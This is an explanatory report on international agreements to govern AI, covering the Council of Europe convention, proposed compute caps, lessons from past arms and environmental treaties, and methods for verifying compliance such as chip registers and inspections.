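The positions were reversed on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover. EU governments regarded security as a matter for each country and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. An interviewee from a civil society organisation told Hoxtell that the Americans hoped strict rules on security would keep out countries such as China. They did not need such rules for that purpose, because the Council of Europe can invite a state that did not help write the treaty to join only after the treaty enters into force and only with the consent of every existing party.

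Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a blanket exemption. The clause says exempt activities should still respect international law, including human rights, which campaigners counted as a success. But a party that uses the exemption does not have to report on its intelligence agencies' AI or open it to the oversight body that the treaty requires.

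Of the 20 states that had signed by late 2026, 15 are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven outside governments that took part in the talks have not signed. So far only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from Council of Europe members because the EU is not one. If four member states had ratified on 10 December 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

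Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the treaty under President Trump. If it does not, the other signatories will have accepted weaker rules on companies to win over a country that is not bound by them. A government can win concessions and then not ratify without acting in bad faith, because the officials who negotiated the treaty may have left office before the ratification vote. Negotiators could guard against this by making a concession conditional, so that a softer clause lapses if the state that asked for it has not ratified within, say, three years.

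### Proposals to limit advanced AI

The Framework Convention sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become, but researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements that would. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The proposal sets limits according to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run.

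| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The draft's upper limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much to train. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

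The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a petition rather than a draft treaty. More than 200 prominent people signed it in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission. In early December 2026, governments were not close to such an agreement. By then, the UN Secretary-General had set a later target, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

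Robert Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries that regulate their AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips.

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) recommends starting with a minimal treaty against AI that escapes control or threatens civilisation. The treaty would not mention human rights or any other value that some governments reject. States could add optional protocols on more divisive subjects later. The Council of Europe's treaty also allows for further instruments, but it begins with the values that Bayer would postpone.

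### Few parties or all

A small group can agree more easily because fewer governments can hold out. The MIRI draft would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. That would deal with the rivalry that matters most for advanced AI, but other countries would find the agreement harder to accept because they would have to follow limits that two governments could change without them. Scher and colleagues hope that nearly all states would join anyway, attracted by access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions.

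They also estimate that an American pause would give a Chinese company about six months to catch up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before developers elsewhere caught up. A small group of countries can therefore start an agreement on superintelligence, but others must join for it to last.

Bayer would admit all the major powers and the main AI companies, arguing that companies control the technology and often agree on standards faster than governments do. Governments would have a veto over basic ethical standards. This would reassure states that fear being outvoted, but it would bring back the problem that has stalled the weapons talks in Geneva. Giving companies seats would make their lobbying more visible, but it would also give them a say in rules meant to restrain them.

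Certification avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require a fixed number of countries to join. A few countries with large markets could start a scheme, and exporters elsewhere would press their governments to qualify. But if the founders were all Western, China could treat the scheme as a trade barrier and set up a rival one.

### Bans, caps and procedures

Red lines are easy to explain to voters, and governments can support the same ban for different reasons, but red lines are harder to write into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans in the AI rules it examined, while some other countries permit the same kind of activity under conditions. A treaty that uses one form does not fit easily into a legal system that uses the other.

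The same study distinguishes bans on conduct from bans on capability. Many countries had laws against fraud before AI, so a ban on using AI for fraud can build on them. Few countries have ever prohibited a machine because of what it is able to do. A ban on models that can copy themselves would also require a test that every party accepts, and a developer would often learn the result only after training the model.

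A cap on computing power avoids that problem, because a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins. Governments do not have to agree on what makes a model dangerous or which values it should follow. But a cap makes bargaining over terms harder and restricts harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

Most governments would find it easiest to accept a duty to follow a procedure, such as assessing an AI system's risks before release, because each country keeps its own laws and makes its own final decision. The Council of Europe's treaty gained signatures this way, but it leaves the parties free to reach opposite results. A rival government would learn little from such an assessment about whether another state was limiting its AI development.

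*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on advanced AI, some of which combine approaches. Seven include on-site inspectors, four require an authority's approval before training, and two limit chip production. The comparison leaves out proposals without detailed enforcement measures, so it overstates how willing drafters in general are to include inspectors.

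### Fixed or adjustable thresholds

With a fixed threshold, each government knows what it has accepted, and its legislature can debate the threshold before ratifying. But a fixed threshold weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

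The parties could respond by lowering the threshold. To keep the same effect after two years, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that hidden facilities become much harder to find as the threshold falls, because smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. A lower threshold would also affect universities and small firms that the agreement did not originally affect.

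The MIRI draft would therefore also prohibit research on more efficient ways to train general AI systems, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban would be the most intrusive part of the agreement, since governments would be watching what people think about and publish, as well as what they build.

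If a technical body can change the threshold, negotiators have to decide who controls that body. A council of two could act quickly, but either member could block a change that hurt its own companies. If every party had to approve, as with amendments to the Council of Europe's treaty, the threshold might stay out of date for years. Negotiators could instead write in a schedule that lowers the threshold by a set amount each year unless the parties vote to stop it. A government that wanted to delay a reduction would then have to win a vote, not just withhold its consent.

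### Benefits and penalties

A country with few data centres gives up little by accepting a cap, but its government has little to show voters in return unless the agreement offers benefits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", proposed by the researcher Belfield and modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI could let countries buy chips if they accept inspections.

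Selling chips to members of the agreement would address developing countries' demand for computing power, and the sellers would know where the chips had gone. It would also spread the hardware that the agreement is meant to control, so a member that later broke the rules would have more computing power. The United States would have to sell chips to some governments whose access it now restricts.

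Penalties reduce the gain from cheating, but they also make governments more reluctant to join. Under the MIRI draft, members would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence, wording broad enough to include sabotage or military force. Such threats might deter a small country but are less credible against the United States or China, since each has nuclear weapons and would have a say in whether it was punished.

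Trade restrictions are less dangerous, and exporters notice them at once, but broad ones require customs officials to know how a product was made. If a certified country banned imports from an uncertified country that were made using AI, an inspector could recognise a chatbot subscription but could not tell whether a shirt's manufacturer had used AI to plan its deliveries. Narrower restrictions on chips and AI services would be easier to apply. Either kind could break existing trade commitments unless the parties changed those too.

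Bayer proposes that member states penalise users who break the rules by cutting off their access to advanced AI models. Programs usually reach a company's model through an application programming interface (API), so providers of advanced models would have to register their APIs with the new organisation. This would work for models that run on a company's own servers, but much less well for models that anyone can download, because users can run those without the developer's API.

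### Leaving the agreement

A government is more willing to join an agreement that it can leave. Any party to the Council of Europe's treaty can withdraw without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect three to four months later. This poses little risk to the other parties, because a state gains no military advantage when it stops protecting its citizens from unfair software.

Under a compute cap, a state could use the same notice period to prepare a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft does not remove this danger, because it lets countries keep their chips. A country that broke away might be able to start quickly. If all AI chips and the factories that make them had been dismantled, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but few governments would agree to dismantle them. Longer notice, or a duty to keep inspectors in place until the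 notice expires, would give other states time to respond. Either would also make signing look more dangerous to a government that does not trust its rival.

The MIRI draft is meant to last until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly for decades. One condition it suggests for lifting the limits is a field of safety research with years of proven success. Relying on conditions avoids a known end date, near which a country could cheat with few consequences. But governments could disagree about whether researchers had met the conditions, and the country with the best-prepared companies would have the strongest reason to say that they had.

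### Objections and the drafters' replies

Critics object that limits on AI would prevent useful inventions. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed limits would do so, and call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They reply that people could keep using today's models and that specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal. The loss could still be large, because a general model that is better at science might help with many diseases at once. Their case depends on how likely extinction is. They argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, while a government that puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably refuse.

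A system that tracks chips and researchers could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues answer that having no agreement would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and international supervision as safeguards. Their answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for a dissident in a country where the police would gain a new reason to question computer scientists, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

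Governments that worry about sovereignty object to outsiders deciding what they may build. Bayer would leave enforcement to each member state, and the Council of Europe let each party choose how to deal with its companies. Both approaches protect sovereignty but give states less assurance that others will comply. Scher and colleagues would give up some sovereignty for more assurance, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A country could accept that argument and still object to a limit of 16 chips because it would also affect its universities.

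Early rules may also lock in mistakes, because nobody yet knows which systems will prove dangerous. The Council of Europe's negotiators tried to avoid this by writing broad principles that do not depend on any particular technology. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stricter limits in stages. But they argue that waiting locks in problems too, because chips become harder to track as they spread, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Models have become much more capable since Scher and colleagues wrote this in November 2025, so an agreement drafted now might already need rules on use that their draft was designed to avoid.

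## What earlier treaties show about compliance

The drafters of AI agreements have borrowed inspections, trade restrictions and offers of technology from older treaties, so the record of those treaties is some guide to what might work. But that record is hard to interpret, because *compliance* means only that a state's conduct matches its promises, and a government can comply fully with a treaty that doesn't change its behavior.

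### Whether treaties change what states do

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian international lawyer, led the first review to combine the statistical research on many kinds of treaties, published in 2022 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

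The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, pollution and trade. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result into a *z-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cut pollution by 6% with a standard error of 2 points would have a z-statistic of 3, and so would one that raised vaccination by 3% with a standard error of 1 point. The method therefore shows how confident researchers can be that treaties have an effect, but not how large the effect is.

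*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

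Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. The researchers counted a treaty as having one if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The study's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned from the start to compare treaties by subject and by enforcement, so they probably did not pick these comparisons because the results were striking. The Council of Europe's AI treaty relies on reports and national supervisors and has no penalties, so it lacks the feature associated with better results.

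These results are a limited guide to agreements on AI. The review may have missed effects that exist, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties lack rigorous studies. It also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Monitoring can still be useful despite the result on transparency, because a breach has to be found before anyone can punish it.

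Some of the underlying data may also be misleading. *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, which predates the review, argues that human rights monitors have become stricter over time. A government can therefore treat prisoners better and still receive the same rating. After correcting for this, the article finds that states that ratify human rights treaties respect those rights more. An AI treaty could have the same problem, because better reporting of incidents would make AI look more dangerous just after the treaty took effect.

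Newer research supports the finding on trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) combined 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the older trade agreement that it replaced in 1995, known as GATT (short for General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade). The estimates varied enormously, but on average membership raised trade between two members by about 23%. On the environment, *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) studied six international organisations from 2008 to 2018. Fine-particle pollution in the countries they worked with fell as their performance improved, but the predicted difference in pollution between the worst and best performance was only about 3%.

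### Promises that cost nothing to keep

Before Hoffman's review, many scholars were more optimistic, because states keep most of their treaties and seldom face punishment. One group, the managerial school, concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that advice and money work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to make. They imagined a school board member who wants to show that cuts to music teaching do no harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a rival district that made no cuts. She finds few in either, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

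They measure a treaty's difficulty by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, so the United States could comply with that limit without changing its plans. An AI treaty could be just as shallow. If no company planned a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap at 10²⁸ would have perfect compliance and no effect until companies' plans changed.

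Treaties that require bigger changes from states need stronger enforcement, because states are more tempted to cheat on them. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two states that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation is not enough if the cut is more than about 37%.

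The history of trade fits this argument. Under GATT, a government could block a ruling against it. States removed that veto when they agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, and Downs and colleagues doubted that states would have accepted those commitments if the veto had remained. Poirier, however, reports in Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. One explanation is that governments enforce trade rules themselves. From 1974 to 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT. A government can answer a tariff with a tariff of similar size, but the obvious retaliation for a secret AI training run is to start racing too, which endangers both sides.

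Oil tankers provide a more encouraging example. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. By analogy, a rule about the equipment in a data centre may be easier to enforce than a rule about how people use a model.

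Downs and colleagues thought that new technology, prices and ideas had produced more cooperation than either punishment or dispute settlement. They also accepted that some deep arms agreements had no provisions for enforcement, but found these agreements hard to interpret because the Soviet Union was changing so much at the time.

### Five treaties and the things they limit

The statistics provide little evidence about which kinds of technology states can control. The table compares AI chips and AI models with what five well-known treaties limit.

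| | Can inspectors count it? | Suppliers | Civilian value | Technical change | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes, by weight | Few | Large | Slow | States and regulated utilities |
| Germs and toxins | Hardly, since germs multiply | Many | Large | Fast | Public and private laboratories |
| Toxic chemicals | Weapons yes, ingredients with difficulty | Many | Large for ingredients | Slow | States for weapons, companies for ingredients |
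| Medium-range missiles | Yes | Two governments | None | Slow | Governments |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Yes, by output | Few large companies at first | Large | Moderate | Companies |
| AI chips | Yes | Very few | Large | Fast | Mostly companies |
| AI models | Hardly, since copying is easy | A growing number | Large | Very fast | Mostly companies |

### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

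The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. It let five states keep their weapons but committed them to work towards disarmament. Argentina called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They check whether enough material to make a bomb is missing, an amount the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

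Iraq passed these inspections for years while it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. Inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but some of the secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires states to disclose more about their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

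In the first 50 years of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, only North Korea withdrew, and no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining. The treaty's effect on other countries is much less certain. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies with differing results. States that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join, so members might not have built them even without the treaty.

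AI chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from few suppliers. Iraq's deception is also a warning for AI, because inspectors who visit only declared data centres would miss a hidden one. Governments do not yet check even the declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU's AI Act and an American order revoked in 2025 both relied on computing figures that companies reported themselves.

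AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material for two reasons. First, a state would have to enrich the fuel from most power reactors further to use it in a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that step, but a company can switch the same chips from a medical model to a prohibited one by running different software. Second, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model would need, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

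### Germs and poisons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected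 the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

Like germs, AI models can be copied and have many peaceful uses, and a harmful one may look harmless until someone tests it. But training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing anthrax, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a better guide to controlling finished models than to controlling training.

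The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. The inspectors also visit private factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are, with the strictest rules for those that have almost no peaceful use.

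The inspectors were less successful with Syria, which joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia had shielded Syria with its veto in the Security Council but could not block the suspension, which needed only a two-thirds majority. Suspension was still a mild penalty for chemical attacks. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but in the treaty's first 25 years none did, perhaps because governments feared making a false accusation or facing a demand in return.

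The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private ownership need not prevent inspections. Factories can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty, and a data centre could similarly shield unrelated work. Negotiators on AI could also copy the treaty's lists of chemicals, which set different rules for different risks. But by the 1990s most armies had little use for chemical weapons, so states gave up much less by banning them than they would by giving up advanced AI.

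### Missiles and factory gates

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side watched the other's missiles being destroyed and inspected its bases at short notice. Each also stationed inspectors outside one missile plant in the other's territory. These inspectors could check any vehicle leaving with a load big enough to be a banned missile, so they did not need to see the production line.

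Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The old inspections might not have detected a new missile made at a different factory, but without inspections the two governments had no agreed way to settle the accusation.

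Inspectors could also count AI chips as they left a factory, and few factories make the most advanced ones, but the count would be harder to interpret. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one proved a breach, whereas finding a chip would prove nothing if an AI treaty allowed millions for civilian use. The missiles also belonged to the two governments that signed the treaty. Most AI chips belong to companies that would not be negotiating the treaty and would lose money under a limit.

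### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members report each year how much of these chemicals they produce, import and export. They also stopped trading them with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer members received extra time and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund to pay for the change. Every UN member state has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 98%.

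Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by the protocol's early results. They cited economists who thought it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and noted that most of the reductions came before ratification. Their criticism applies better to the original treaty, which required only a partial cut, than to the later amendments that ended most production.

In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed rising emissions of one CFC, although governments had declared almost no production of it. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

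The protocol's trade rules suit AI because chips, like CFCs in the 1980s, come from few companies. Its fund is one way to meet poorer countries' demand for capacity-building. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change then binds all members without a new round of ratification. Members of an AI treaty could lower a compute threshold in the same way.

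Chemical companies, however, could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from the change. An AI company that had to stop building more capable models would have no obvious replacement to sell. Scientists anywhere can also measure CFCs in the atmosphere, but they could not detect a prohibited training run this way.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researcher Belfield to combine an International AI Agency with national rules on computing power, the Secure Chips Agreement and an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI.

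With an international agency, states would not have to take a rival's word about its data centres. They could also treat a rival's refusal to cooperate as evidence against it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a government obstructs nuclear inspections, other states may presume it has something to hide. The agency would not need perfect equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that chip-monitoring devices should reveal tampering but need not make it impossible, because IAEA inspectors also work by detecting interference.

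The IAEA's history also suggests that states could create an agency before they agree on limits. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and at first mainly promoted peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency could likewise begin by training regulators and comparing tests. But technical help can spread the capability that a later treaty is meant to limit. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

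The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest on who would be inspected. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the safeguards it imposes on its other members. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss most of the world's large-scale computing. The IAEA's record with countries such as Iraq is therefore weak evidence of whether a superpower would let international officials into its most valuable laboratories.

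The agency would also need a rule to check. Nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium, whose danger nobody disputes. For AI, Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could prove a developer had stayed below a computing limit when nobody knew whether the limit made the world safer. The monitoring equipment may also arrive late. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries might be making advanced chips.

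NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can decide whether an arms agreement survives: whether the parties can detect a serious violation, how soon they detect it, and how they respond. An agency monitoring an AI agreement could help with the first two. Governments would still decide how to respond, as they do with the IAEA, which can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone. The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

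An independent agency would be more useful, but states would find it harder to accept. Böhmelt found that pollution fell more where environmental organisations had more money and more freedom from governments. The United States voted against even a scientific panel on AI, so it is unlikely to give an inspectorate much money or freedom. It might accept inspections more easily if American and Chinese officials inspected each other's data centres, as American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missiles, while an international agency inspected everyone else's. Other countries could then fairly repeat Argentina's complaint about the NPT, because the agency would inspect their data centres but not those of the two largest AI powers.

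## How compliance could be checked

Data centre inspectors, whether they work for an international agency or a rival government, have to establish where the AI chips are, how many there are, what they are computing, and which models result. Baker and colleagues turn these questions into claims that inspectors could test. A state would claim that it has no undeclared data centres, that its declared ones do no undeclared work, that it has described the declared work truthfully, and that the models, data and code involved meet the rules.

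If all four claims are true, the state has not broken the rules on a large scale. But a state that wants to cheat has to get past only one of the checks, and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a lie about declared data centres but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. A cheating state that knows these odds will build a hidden one, and the whole system then has a 30% chance of catching it.

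### Why inspectors would start with chips

Developers also need data, algorithms and electricity, but these are harder to track than chips. Data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy, and electricity has many other uses. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could therefore number new chips at the factory and track them from there. Large buildings and powerful cooling equipment can also reveal a frontier training run.

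### How long a prohibited run would take

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Koopmanschap and Barten found outright limits in four proposals, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves during training, the run takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

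A developer can do this work quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. The table assumes about one kilowatt per chip, which matches Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
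| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A computing site small enough to pass for a hospital would need eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a month to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. States enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to track nearly every chip, because they could not rely on spotting suspicious buildings.

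A violator could also split a training run across several sites that each look harmless. This used to be impractical over long distances because chips that train a model together have to exchange results. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the technique will work for the largest ones.

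The run times in the table also limit how far apart inspections can be. A run on 100,000 chips could start just after one monthly inspection and finish before the next. Inspectors would then find a finished model, which its owner could already have copied, instead of a run they could stop. Even inspectors who came every three months would have three chances to catch a run on 10,000 chips. Governments also need time to respond, so the longest workable gap between inspections may be shorter than the run itself.

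If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate the MIRI draft cites, a model that now takes 289 days to train on 10,000 chips would take 96 days in a year and 32 days in two years. By then, training it would use only about a ninth of the prohibited amount of computation, so the developer could train it legally.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. After a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning would therefore take less than three days on 10,000 chips. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this work, which the same chips would reach in about seven hours. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer before replying. A limit on training does not cover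 this extra computing, because it is spread over millions of ordinary requests.

Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit on computing indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production, at considerable cost.

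### Finding the chips

A chip register lists who owns each chip and where it is, and owners update it when they sell or move chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that determined governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to include, but companies have already sold millions. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, and one per cent of those would be enough for the 289-day run.

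Inspectors can test the register by visiting data centres, comparing serial numbers and leaving cameras behind to show whether anyone removes chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but cite a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors replica servers that did not work, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the equipment runs and check the identities of the people showing it to them.

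A cheaper check is to ask owners to hand in a few randomly chosen chips within a day or two. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them abroad. If inspectors ask for 300 chips, they have a 95% chance of requesting at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies and consulates as collection points. Those sites might suit exports to Malaysia or Singapore, but under a treaty with China both sides would presumably want a neutral location.

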